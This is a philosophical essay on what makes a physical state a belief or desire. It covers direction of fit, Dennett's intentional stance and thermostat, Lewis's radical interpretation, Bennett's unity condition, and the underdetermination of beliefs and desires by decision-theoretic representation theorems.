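# When a physical system counts as having beliefs and desires

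## The question: what makes a physical state a belief or a desire

Beliefs and desires are the states of mind that people cite most often to explain what somebody does. Hana reaches for a glass on the table because she wants a drink of water and believes that there is water in the glass. Such explanations raise an old problem in the philosophy of mind. If Hana is entirely physical, her belief and her desire must be physical states of her, or at least depend on such states, yet we can describe her neurons firing without mentioning water. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, David Papineau uses the belief that Lima is the capital of Peru to ask how an arrangement of neurons can be about a city that the believer has never seen. A general answer would specify what has to be true of a brain, an animal or a machine for some of its physical states to be beliefs or desires, and for those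 states to be about one thing rather than another.

### Belief, desire and direction of fit

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines it as roughly the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. Belief in this sense need not involve hesitation or reflection, so it includes believing that one has a head or that a coffee mug is on the desk. The thing a person takes to be true is called a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence and its translation both express. A person can also take other attitudes towards the same proposition, such as hoping, doubting or wanting.

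Desire is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts from the effects that desire usually has. For example, if Nora wants tea, she tends to make herself some, finds the thought of it pleasant, keeps thinking about it, and judges that it would be a good idea. Theorists disagree about which of these effects is essential. The most widely held view is that the tendency to act is essential. In a more careful version of this view, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, so the definition of desire depends on belief.

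The content of a state is what it represents. A belief's content is a truth condition, the way the world has to be for the belief to be true. A desire's content is a satisfaction condition, the way the world has to become for the person to get what she wants. Hana's belief is true if and only if there is water in the glass.

In 1957, Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of how beliefs and desires differ. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases do not match his own list, the mistake is in his shopping, but if they do not match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list, even though the two lists might contain exactly the same words. Anscombe was contrasting the thought a person has in acting with the thought of an observer. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this difference is now called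 "direction of fit". Later writers applied it to belief and desire. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares beliefs to assertions and desires to commands.

This metaphor has proved hard to turn into a definition. Michael Smith (1994) proposed that a belief that p tends to go out of existence when the person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and dispose her to bring p about. When Hana sees that the glass is empty, she stops believing there is water in it but still wants there to be, so she goes to the tap. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, give counterexamples to both parts of this definition. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles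 on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Requiring that she accept what she sees would make the definition circular, because to accept it is to believe it. Sue, a fair-weather football fan, stops wanting her team to win as soon as it starts losing. They argue that saying beliefs *ought* to give way to contrary perceptions doesn't help, since one must still specify which perceptions without mentioning belief.

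These are good objections to using direction of fit to define belief on its own. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by their causal roles, may reply that we should define belief, desire and perception together, by their relations to one another and to the system's inputs and outputs, so that none of them has to come first. Whether or not this reply works, the contrast between the two lists still describes what a definition has to capture.

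### Two questions about one glass of water

Suppose that a certain state of Hana's brain is her belief that there is water in the glass. The status question is what makes a physical state like this one a belief, a desire or neither. Hana's state could have had the same content and been a desire, as when she sits down at a dinner table and wants there to be water in the glass. It could also have been neither, like the concentration of salt in her blood, which affects whether she drinks but which no one considers a belief or a desire. The content question is why her belief is about water in the glass rather than about something else, such as gin or the table.

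The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) draws a similar line, though its version of the status question is only what makes a state have any content at all. It notes that the debate has tended to focus on why states have the particular contents they do. Explaining what makes a state a belief takes more than explaining why it has content. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this steers the bacteria down, away from oxygen-rich water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske was willing to say that the magnets represent the direction of safe water. But he denied that the bacteria have beliefs, because they lack a connected set of representational systems, shaped by learning and ready to guide behaviour. He thought that how rich the set must be was largely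 a matter of terminology.

### Vehicles, and what lies upstream and downstream of them

Whatever carries a content must itself be something physical. Philosophers call it the vehicle: in Hana's case, presumably, some pattern of neural firing. Frances Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, adds that when a representation causes something, it does so in virtue of its vehicle. Her example is an adding machine. Suppose that physical states p1 and p2 together cause the machine to go into state p3. One mapping, the realization function f_R, takes these physical states to symbols, say the numerals "2", "3" and "5". A further mapping, the interpretation function f_I, takes the symbols to numbers. The machine adds if there are mappings under which, for all its inputs,

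f_I(f_R(p3)) = f_I(f_R(p1)) + f_I(f_R(p2)).

The causal interactions are all among the p's. The numbers are connected to them only through the mappings, and a theory of content has to justify choosing those mappings over others.

*Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea, 2013) uses an invented device to show how much choice there is in saying what a physical system represents. The device has two input panels, each showing some blobs. It cuts every blob on the left into as many pieces as there are blobs on the right, cuts every blob on the right into as many pieces as there are blobs on the left, and then merges the pieces in pairs, one from each side. If two blobs and three blobs go in, six come out, so the device multiplies. But the total area coming out equals the total area that went in, so the device also adds. According to Shea, whether it counts as adding or multiplying depends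 on the task it is used for. It is an adder when a printer uses it to estimate ink, and a multiplier when a child uses it to learn her tables. The task even affects which physical states count as different vehicles, the things that carry content, since a small difference in area matters to the printer but not to the child. If he is right, someone could know everything about a system's workings and still not know what its states represent.

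(Some philosophers doubt that every belief needs a vehicle of its own. The encyclopedia entry on belief imagines Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Those who think of belief as a pattern of actual and possible behaviour would credit him with beliefs about tax deadlines without looking inside him.)

So a natural approach is to look at how a state connects with things beyond it. Upstream facts are about what causes a state or how it is produced. For Hana's belief, they include the light coming off the glass, the state of her retinas, and her having learned long ago what water looks like. Downstream facts are about what the state causes, especially the behaviour it helps to produce, such as Hana reaching for the glass, gripping it and swallowing the water. A belief does little to produce behaviour without a desire. Someone who expects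 rain will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and if Hana had been worried about her laptop, the same belief would have led her to push the glass away.

Whether a state is a belief seems to depend on both what causes it and what it causes. Suppose a fault in Hana's brain throws her arm forward at random, whether or not a glass is there, and her hand once happens to close on a glass of water. The movement is right, but it would be odd to call the faulty state a belief that there is water there, because the glass played no part in causing it. Now suppose the glass throws a faint reflection onto her spectacles. The reflection depends on the glass as strictly as her belief about the glass does, but nobody would call it a belief, because it guides nothing she does.

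### Why causing and resembling are not enough

It is doubtful that aboutness, which philosophers also call intentionality, is simply one of the familiar physical relations. Franz Brentano, who brought the topic into modern philosophy in 1874, later explained why in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes. A cause and its effect must both exist, and so must two things that resemble each other. But when someone thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. Brentano wondered whether thinking of something was a relation at all, and suggested the word "quasi-relational".

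Roderick Chisholm made this into an argument that intentionality cannot be a physical relation, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories illustrates it with everyday examples. If the sun shines on a garden, there must be a sun and a garden, but Billy can love Santa and hope to meet a unicorn though neither exists. One reply is that thoughts about unicorns get their content from thoughts about horses and horns, which do exist. This may work for unicorns, but it works less well for Hana's belief that there is water in the glass when the glass is empty. The glass and water both exist, but the water in the glass, which is what she believes in, does not.

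The argument rules out the simple view that each belief is about whatever stands in a certain physical relation to it at the time. A belief's content could still depend on a wider set of physical facts that can hold while the glass is empty, such as what has caused states of that kind on other occasions or what they have usually led to.

Explaining representation by resemblance also has problems. Egan notes that resemblance, unlike representation, is symmetric. If a street map resembles the streets, the streets also resemble the map, but they do not represent it. Resemblance is also too common, because any reasonably complex set of internal states will share its structure with many things outside the system.

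Causation is more promising, but it has trouble explaining error. Suppose that a state represents cats if and only if cats alone cause it. Joan sees a small fox in poor light and takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused the state, the state means at best "cat or small fox", and Joan was right. On this account, whatever causes the state by mistake becomes part of what it represents, so the state can never be mistaken. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Papineau shows that desires have a version of it too. Just as a plastic ice-cream can cause the belief that there is an ice-cream in front of you, acting on a desire can have results that the person never wanted. When Hana reaches for the water, she gets a wet sleeve as well. A theory of content therefore has to explain which causes and which results give the states their content.

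### Five tests for a criterion

In 2007 William Ramsey proposed five conditions on a theory of mental representation, and Egan lists them with four of her own. Together with the contrast between the shopper and the detective, these conditions give five tests for any criterion of belief and desire.

As the case of Joan and the fox illustrates, a criterion must allow for misrepresentation, that is, for a state whose content does not match the world. Many philosophers regard the possibility of misrepresentation as the mark of genuine representation. Tree rings and smoke carry what H. P. Grice called natural meaning, which does not allow for it. If there is no fire, then the smoke did not mean fire. Egan distinguishes them from states like beliefs for this reason. A criterion must also allow for unsatisfied desires. People do not always get what they want, so a criterion on which Hana must have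 wanted whatever she ended up with is wrong.

A criterion must also distinguish belief from desire. A theory that only gave each state in Hana's head its correct content would not distinguish her desire to drink from her belief that she is drinking. The dispute over Smith's definition shows how hard it is to draw this distinction without assuming it.

A criterion must also exclude trivial cases. Ramsey uses the term pan-representationalism for the danger of counting things that plainly represent nothing as representations. Shea stresses that correlations are everywhere, so a criterion that required only correlation would count the reflection on Hana's spectacles as a representation. Similarly, if desiring something were merely being disposed to act in ways that bring it about, a woman with a stutter would desire to stutter. A criterion can also exclude too much. A person can apparently wish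 that she had never been born, or that pi were a rational number, though no action could bring either about. Some defenders of the action-based view reply that these are wishes and not true desires, which seems a little ad hoc.

A criterion should assign reasonably definite contents. Hana's belief is about water in a glass, not about the pattern of light on her retinas, although that pattern is also among its causes. Egan ties this closely to misrepresentation, because unless a state has a settled truth condition, we cannot say when it is false. The contents need only be reasonably definite because ordinary beliefs have blurred edges. It is unclear, for example, whether Hana's belief would be true of a glass of weak squash. Egan doubts that any physical relation makes contents even this definite. She thinks the theorist's explanatory purposes settle what the physical facts leave open. In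 a *Brains Blog* précis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that representing involves any special relation between a state and what it is about. Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, presents this position as an alternative both to realism about representations and to treating them as useful fictions.

Finally, content should explain behaviour. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes Dretske's example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant. Hana's case ought to be different, since she reaches *because* she believes that the glass has water in it. Yet if vehicles are the only causes, one could in principle trace the whole path from retina to arm without mentioning water, and it is then unclear what is left for content to explain. Shea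 replies that content explains how Hana manages to deal with the things around her, which the causal story inside her head does not. Egan thinks that a full computational theory, with its facts about how inner states vary with outer ones, could explain that too, and that talk of content is a helpful gloss on it. An older dispute is about whether reasons cause what people do or only make sense of it. Since Donald Davidson, most philosophers have taken them to be causes. The test as it stands does not settle these disputes. It requires only that Hana's reaching for the glass be no accident relative to what she believes and wants.

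Most theories meant to pass these tests belong to one of two families. Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires the best rational interpretation assigns to it. Teleosemanticists hold that a state's content depends on the function of that state, or of the mechanisms that make or use it. This function usually comes from a history of selection.

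## Interpretationism: beliefs and desires as the best rational explanation

People often explain one another's actions by the reasons behind them. Interpretationists use this practice to answer both the status question and the content question. The three best-known versions of interpretationism come from the American philosophers Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis. They disagree about what a rational interpretation has to fit and how seriously to take the idea of an interpreter.

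### Three versions

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways an opponent could predict a chess computer's next move. She could trace the currents through its circuits (the physical stance) or, if she had the program, work through its instructions (the design stance). She could also assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, work out the best move, and expect that one (the intentional stance). The best chess computers of the day were already too complex for anyone, even their designers, to predict in practice from the first two stances, so opponents had to use the third. At this point Dennett claimed only that it was useful to treat the computer as if it had beliefs and desires. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made the much stronger claim that any system whose behaviour one can predict reliably and in quantity from the intentional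 stance is a believer in the fullest sense. On this view, the system believes that p if and only if the belief that p occurs in the most predictive interpretation of it.

Dennett's basic rule is that an interpreter should attribute to a system the beliefs and desires it ought to have. The beliefs are roughly all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Hana has been looking at the table, so the interpreter attributes to her the belief that there is water in her glass, but no belief about the number of threads in the tablecloth. Her desires start with survival, food, comfort and the avoidance of pain, and extend to whatever she believes is a means to these. To attribute a false belief, the interpreter must explain how the system came to hold it, and most of that explanation will consist of true beliefs. If the glass is empty, Hana may still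 believe there is water in it because she believes, truly, that Nora said she had filled it and that Nora is seldom wrong. The interpreter also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and revises that assumption downward when the system falls short.

Davidson approached the subject through language. Suppose a stranger says "es regnet" when it is raining. If we knew that he believed it was raining, we could guess what his sentence meant, and if we knew what it meant, we could tell what he believed. Davidson's radical interpreter starts with neither piece of knowledge. According to Byrne's *Interpretivism*, her official evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. She begins by applying charity, the rule that an interpretation should, other things equal, make the system reasonable or mostly right. So she looks for a systematic way to assign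 truth conditions to the stranger's sentences that makes most of the sentences he holds true come out true by her own judgment. Davidson claimed that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's beliefs and meanings is "all there is to learn".

(Byrne complains that holding a sentence true is already an attitude, so it is odd to allow it as evidence when beliefs are off limits. Davidson's version also applies only to creatures with a language. As *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* notes, he thought that no others had beliefs. Dennett, by contrast, is happy to say that a mouse wants the cheese and believes that the cat is by the other hole.)

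Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, made the problem more general. Suppose we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what goes on inside him, what has happened to him before, and what would have happened if things had been different. Call these facts P. Lewis asks how P determines Karl's beliefs and desires, both as we would express them and as Karl would, and the meanings of Karl's sentences. He answers that P determines all of these together, to the extent that anything does, through six constraints. He thinks the constraints are just common sense about people, set out in an orderly way.

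Two of them do most of the work on belief and desire. The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves. Of all the things he could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for the highest. The principle of charity requires that he believe and desire what he ought to. A crude version would simply give Karl our own beliefs, but Lewis prefers to allow for the different life Karl has led. There should be some inductive method I and some system of basic values V such that, approximately,

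I(our evidence) = our beliefs, and I(Karl's evidence) = Karl's beliefs;

V(our beliefs) = our desires, and V(Karl's beliefs) = Karl's desires.

Karl can therefore be wrong wherever we would have been wrong in his place. The other four constraints connect his attitudes with his language. Karl mostly tries to speak the truth and expects others to do the same. A finite set of rules generates the meanings of his sentences. His beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say, and they are the same whether we report them in his language or ours.

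Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on speech. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then work out what Karl's words mean.

### Why belief and desire come together

Suppose the effort of reaching for the glass has a value of −1 for Hana, and staying put is worth 0. If she is 90 per cent sure there is water in the glass and values a drink at 2, reaching is worth 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. If she is only 20 per cent sure, but so thirsty that she values a drink at 9, reaching is also worth 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8. We cannot tell from her reaching whether she is confident and slightly thirsty or doubtful and parched. If we knew either her belief or her desire, we could work out the other.

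This is why interpretationists assign beliefs and desires jointly. Even in Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's method, where the interpreter fills in the beliefs first, she must then check that they still fit once she has added the desires. Dennett says that this circularity is no accident. He thinks only a few things constrain it from outside: what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

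Belief and desire still have different roles within the package. The clearest statement is a simplified model from Lewis's later work, which Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, reconstructs. A probability function P (no longer the physical facts) gives Hana's degrees of belief in the different ways the world might be, and a utility function U gives the value she puts on each. The pair fits her only if, for any evidence e she might receive, she would then perform an act a with the highest value of

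Σ P(w | a, e) × U(w),

where the sum is over all the possible worlds w. A full description of what a system would do after every possible sequence of inputs is its policy, so the pair has to fit Hana's whole policy and not merely the things she happens to do. Evidence changes her probabilities but leaves U alone. When she sees that the glass is empty, P changes, U stays as it was, and she goes to the tap.

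This resembles Michael Smith's proposal that beliefs give way to contrary perceptions while desires survive them, but it handles the counterexamples better. The driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road would expect to see them even if the road were dry, so the probability that it is dry hardly falls. Sue's case is harder to explain, because she stops wanting her team to win once it is losing. She may only ever have wanted to be on the winning side. If her basic desires changed instead, her case falls outside the model, which, as Elliott notes, makes no provision for such changes.

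Very different combinations of beliefs and desires can provably fit the same behaviour, so Lewis added limits on what it is intelligible to want or expect. For example, other things equal, we should not interpret anybody as having a basic craving for a saucer of mud.

### The thermostat

If being predictable as a rational agent is enough for having beliefs, then many things might have them. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett replies that the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

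A thermostat is harder to dismiss as a believer. From the physical stance, it is a piece of metal that bends as it cools and closes a switch. From the design stance, it is a device for keeping a room at a set temperature. From the intentional stance, it wants the room to be warmer and believes that turning on the boiler will make it so. Dennett is willing to call this belief, though only of a very minimal kind. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism attached to a water tank would regulate the water level. So the most we can say is that it believes that something is too F, for some unspecified property F. Its states are about this boiler only because it is wired to this boiler.

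Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat by giving it an eye that can pick out shivering people, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. With each improvement, the device could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, and it becomes easier to say what its states are about. Eventually there is practically only one interpretation left. He sees no moment in this process at which belief begins.

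Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher who took the intentional stance seriously, agreed that there is no sharp line but thought that the simple thermostat was on the wrong side of it. Suppose we say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room at about 68 degrees. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, points out that we can replace this with the statement that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A single mechanism covers every case. When that happens, he thinks, the physical account should prevail and the intentional one is false, however useful it may be. His unity condition is that a system has genuine beliefs and desires only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs for which

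1. one intentional account covers the whole class, because on each occasion the system did what it thought was the way to get a certain kind of goal, G; and
2. no one mechanistic generalization covers the class.

A generalization is mechanistic if the inputs are all of one sensory kind and the outputs are all of one kind of movement, allowing for a few adjustable settings. Bennett's example is a chameleon catching a fly with its tongue. The chameleon looks as if it wants the fly, but if we found that the fly's location simply set the direction of the tongue, we might well conclude that this was the whole explanation. By contrast, consider an animal that finds rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and that runs, digs, swims or keeps still as the occasion requires. Its inputs have in common only that each is evidence that some movement would get it a rabbit.

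Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies and still catch them intentionally. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong intuition that it is pursuing a goal, but if it makes that movement in response to many kinds of clue, it meets the condition anyway.

The same reasoning can help to settle what an animal believes or wants. A monkey that gives its leopard call might want the others to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. Bennett would credit it with the first desire only if no simpler explanation covers all the situations in which it calls. Calling when the others are already in the trees would not be enough, since the monkey might just want them to stay there.

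A lot depends on how we count kinds. A thermostat with a second sensor for shivering would have two mechanisms, and presumably it would then have a trace of belief. Bennett accepts intermediate cases like this. He also accepts that the unity condition isn't sufficient. An animal might have many mechanisms for getting rabbits by coincidence, like a man who hates forty cities for forty different reasons and discovers that they all have the same system of local government. "It wants rabbits" would then sum up what the animal has done so far, but it would give us no reason to expect the animal to chase the next rabbit in some new way. The desire has explanatory force only if something accounts for the animal's having so many mechanisms with the same result. Bennett suggests that either natural selection or the animal's own ability to learn could do this.

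### The perfect physicist

Dennett replies that people and animals differ from the lectern because the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict them. This leads to another objection, which he credits to Robert Nozick. What is practical depends on who is making the prediction. Martians who were good enough at physics could calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict the closing prices days in advance. They could predict us without attributing beliefs to us, just as engineers can predict thermostats. It seems to follow that we are believers from our own point of view but not from theirs, in which case whether we have beliefs is not an objective fact about us.

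Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They could predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But he could have placed the same order with many other movements, and the market would have responded in the same way. A Martian who didn't see this would have missed a real pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest. An Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone with someone who is bringing the boss to dinner within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. His success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating every swerve and near-collision on the way.

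Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, tied this idea of a pattern to compression. Roughly, data contain a real pattern if one can describe them more briefly than by listing every item, even if the shorter description gets a few items wrong. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule. One can predict a great deal about the grid by tracking the shapes that move across it and ignoring the individual cells. Beliefs and desires are supposed to relate to neurons as these shapes relate to cells. Millhouse (2021) thinks it is unclear how realist this view is about beliefs. He proposes a more demanding test, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system faithfully as having the pattern. If the pattern is really there, a short program should be able to compute the interpretation.

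McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, are not persuaded by the contest. They think the Martian is puzzled only because Dennett makes him reason forwards from each moment to the next. A Martian restricted in this way would be just as puzzled by someone who glanced at a clear slope and predicted that a falling rock would cross a line painted halfway down, even though the rock has no beliefs. They also object that Dennett defines the intentional stance in terms of belief and desire and then explains belief in terms of the intentional stance.

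McGregor and Chrisley's alternative is an "ultra-scientist" who knows physics but has no concept of a mind. She studies a small blob on the floor beneath two chutes ten centimetres apart. A ball rolls down a rugged surface and drops out of one of the chutes within five seconds. In over 90 per cent of trials, the blob also reaches the spot beneath that chute within five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed. She wants to predict which side the blob will be on after three seconds, without knowing how the blob works. She can tell from how the ball was released which chute it will come out of, and therefore where the blob will probably end up. Since the blob is too slow to cross at the last moment, it should already be on that side after three seconds. They call this temporal interpolation, because it fills in the middle of a process from its beginning and its expected end.

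They work through a simplified version with numbers. Suppose half of the releases are "left" releases, which send the ball left 99 per cent of the time, and the other half send it right 99 per cent of the time. The blob ends up under the correct chute 90 per cent of the time, and it can't end up on one side if it travels towards the other. If the blob travels right after a "left" release, then either it misses the ball, which has a probability of 0.10, or the ball goes the wrong way, which has a probability of at most 0.01. So the probability that a release is a "left" release and the blob travels right is at most 0.11. Since "left" releases have a probability of 0.50, the blob travels left after at least (0.50 − 0.11) / 0.50 = 78 per cent of them.

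So far, this gives the ultra-scientist something like a goal, but nothing like a belief. For all she knows, the ball attracts the blob as a magnet attracts iron. Now suppose the surface is inside a lead-lined box in a vacuum. Shortly after the ball starts rolling, the box closes, and she uses a magnetic field to divert the ball to the other chute. No influence from the diversion can reach the blob in time. She should therefore still expect the blob to go where it would have ended up under the ball in a normal trial, even though that is now the wrong place. Being under the ball plays the role of a goal, and the normal trial plays the role of a belief that is false in this case. Using only physics, she has reached a version of the principle that agents do what would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true.

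This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that explaining things by beliefs and goals is just a human habit, but it is less clear that it answers Nozick. The ultra-scientist reasons from where the blob ends up because the surface is so rugged that the releases that send the ball left look to her like an arbitrary list. McGregor and Chrisley say that she would not need to if the list had a simple pattern, and one of their conditions is that temporal interpolation be the *most practical* way of predicting the system. A perfect physicist might find another way just as practical. McGregor and Chrisley also decline to say what this implies about whether the blob has beliefs or goals.

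I think the objection refutes the idea that being a believer just means being hard to predict in other ways, but Bennett's condition survives it. Davidson took Bennett to imply that an animal could stop counting as having beliefs if somebody discovered the mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett replied that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether we know about it. Even if a Martian could predict every one of a dog's rabbit hunts from physics, and didn't care what the hunts had in common, there would still be no single physical mechanism that covered them all.

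### Whether there has to be an interpreter

If these patterns exist no matter who is looking, we may not need to mention an interpreter, and Lewis says we don't. He describes a "mighty knower" who starts with the physical facts about Karl and works out the rest, but only to dramatize the question of how the physical facts determine the others.

Byrne thinks that Dennett and Davidson are different, and that both hold something like the following to be true a priori, that is, knowable without empirical investigation:

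x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter, given the relevant facts about x, would judge that x believes that p.

Byrne calls this view "interpretivism", and William Child's 1994 book, *Causality, Interpretation and the Mind*, discusses a similar view under the name "interpretationism". On a strong reading, believing that p consists in being open to this interpretation. On a weak reading, the interpreter's verdicts and the facts about belief merely coincide, and neither holds because of the other. Byrne argues that the statement supports only the weak reading. An interpreter's verdicts are themselves beliefs, so they presuppose what the strong reading is supposed to explain. If my beliefs depend on an interpreter's beliefs, then hers presumably depend on someone else's.

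If the interpreter is much like an actual person, even the weak reading is false. Byrne imagines someone who notices a rabbit while out walking, gives no sign of it, and has forgotten it by the time she gets home. She briefly believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but an observer who knew everything she actually did could not tell that she had. The observer would need to know what she *would* have done in other circumstances, such as meeting a rabbit hunter just afterwards, and no one following another person around knows all such facts. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives a different reason for not making belief depend on the abilities of real observers. We cannot see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but it would be absurd to refuse on those grounds to say that bees see ultraviolet colours.

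I think we should treat the interpreter as a device for stating which facts fix a system's beliefs and desires, and by what rules, rather than conclude with Byrne that interpretivism is false. We can then give her the whole policy, as Lewis in effect does by including in P what Karl would have done. The regress also disappears, because nobody has to do any interpreting. The interpreter's standards are still human, since charity requires Karl to believe what he ought to believe, and we decide what that is. Lewis was unapologetic about this, asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?"

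Versions of interpretationism differ over which facts the imagined interpreter gets. On a pure version, she gets only the system's policy and its surroundings, so two systems that are alike in these respects have the same beliefs and desires. On a supplemented version, she also gets facts about what is inside the system or how it came to exist. Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that looks up what a typical human would do after each possible history of stimulation. He denied that it would have any beliefs, even though its policy is a human one. Byrne finds this debatable, but notes that anyone who agrees with Peacocke can tell the interpreter about the computer. The same issue about inner workings arises for Blockhead, an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table, and a similar issue about history arises for Swampman,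 a duplicate of a person formed by chance.

Lewis later supplemented his view. In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, he said he had stated his original problem in an "unduly individualistic" way. As Elliott explains, Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states that cause behaviour, and he identified them by the roles they typically play in creatures of the same kind. Karl might therefore believe that he is a fool and want to be famous even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that belief or desire. He need only be in the states that usually play the corresponding roles in other people.

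## How far behaviour alone can settle the interpretation

On a cloudy morning, Hana has to decide whether to take an umbrella to work. Let p be her degree of belief that it will rain, a what she gains from having the umbrella if it rains, and b what it costs her to carry it if it doesn't. If she maximises expected utility, she takes it when

p·a > (1 − p)·b.

Suppose she takes it. Perhaps she is 90 per cent sure of rain, doesn't much mind getting wet (a = 1) and hates carrying things (b = 5), since 0.9 × 1 is more than 0.1 × 5. Or perhaps she thinks rain is only 20 per cent likely but is wearing a suede coat (a = 10, b = 1), since 0.2 × 10 is more than 0.8 × 1. Like her reaching for the glass, this one choice fits both interpretations. But an interpreter who knows Hana's whole policy has many more choices to go on, including some she will never face. For example, if someone offered her a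 choice between £10 if it rains and £10 if it stays dry, the first Hana would bet on rain and the second would bet on a dry day.

So more behaviour does narrow things down. How far it does so depends on what else we assume about her.

### What a representation theorem proves

The most precise answers come from decision theory. A representation theorem starts with a person's preferences among options and proves that, if they satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she had particular probabilities and utilities and were maximising expected utility. In the best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. If Hana's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function U that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers act f to act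 g if and only if

Σ P(s) × U(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × U(g(s)),

where the sums are over the states s. The £10 bets show roughly how this works. If Hana would rather have the prize riding on rain than on a dry day, she thinks rain is more likely. By comparing rain with the results of coin tosses in the same way, we can put a number on how likely she thinks it is. Once we have her probabilities, her choices among gambles reveal her utilities.

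This method assumes that £10 is worth the same to Hana whether or not it rains. If she is indifferent between the two bets, she might give rain a probability of 0.5 and value the prize at 1 in either case. But she might instead give rain a probability of 0.8 and value the prize at 0.625 if it rains and 2.5 if it doesn't, because there is more to spend money on in good weather. This also fits her indifference, since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 are both 0.5.

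The same trick works for all her choices at once. Take any other probability function Q that gives every state some chance, and let the utility of a consequence c depend on the state s in which it occurs:

V(s, c) = P(s) × U(c) / Q(s).

When we multiply V by Q, the Q cancels, so every act has the same expected utility as before. We could not work out from any choice among acts, actual or hypothetical, whether Hana has P and U or Q and V. Savage's theorem gives a unique answer only because it excludes utilities like V. This exclusion is often sensible, but it is an assumption about what Hana wants that we did not get from her behaviour.

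### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

Lewis and Davidson both hoped that a representation theorem would let an interpreter infer a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem can do this. They are responding to interpretationists who think the physical facts determine what a person believes and desires. They argue that each theorem either allows too many interpretations, requires more consistency than real people have, or relies on information that an interpreter could not get from the physical facts.

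Lewis and Davidson favoured Ethan Bolker's theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which people have preferences among propositions. The theorem's axioms are fairly modest, but they allow too many interpretations. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of two propositions about Karla, that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, and that she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. Presumably there is often a fact about which of these she thinks more likely, but however many of her preferences we know, they may fit both answers.

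We can see why with some invented numbers. Suppose that P and U represent Karla's preferences, that U gives a tautology a utility of 0, and that nothing has a utility as low as −2. Then the following also represent her preferences:

Q(X) = P(X) × (1 + U(X)/2) and V(X) = U(X) / (1 + U(X)/2).

If P gives the London proposition a probability of 0.40 and the Copenhagen one 0.38, and their utilities are 0.5 and 1, then Q gives them probabilities of 0.50 and 0.57. The Copenhagen proposition is therefore the more probable of the two under Q, although V ranks all propositions by desirability in the same order as U. Assuming that Karla's utilities are unbounded avoids this result, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that anyone has unbounded utilities.

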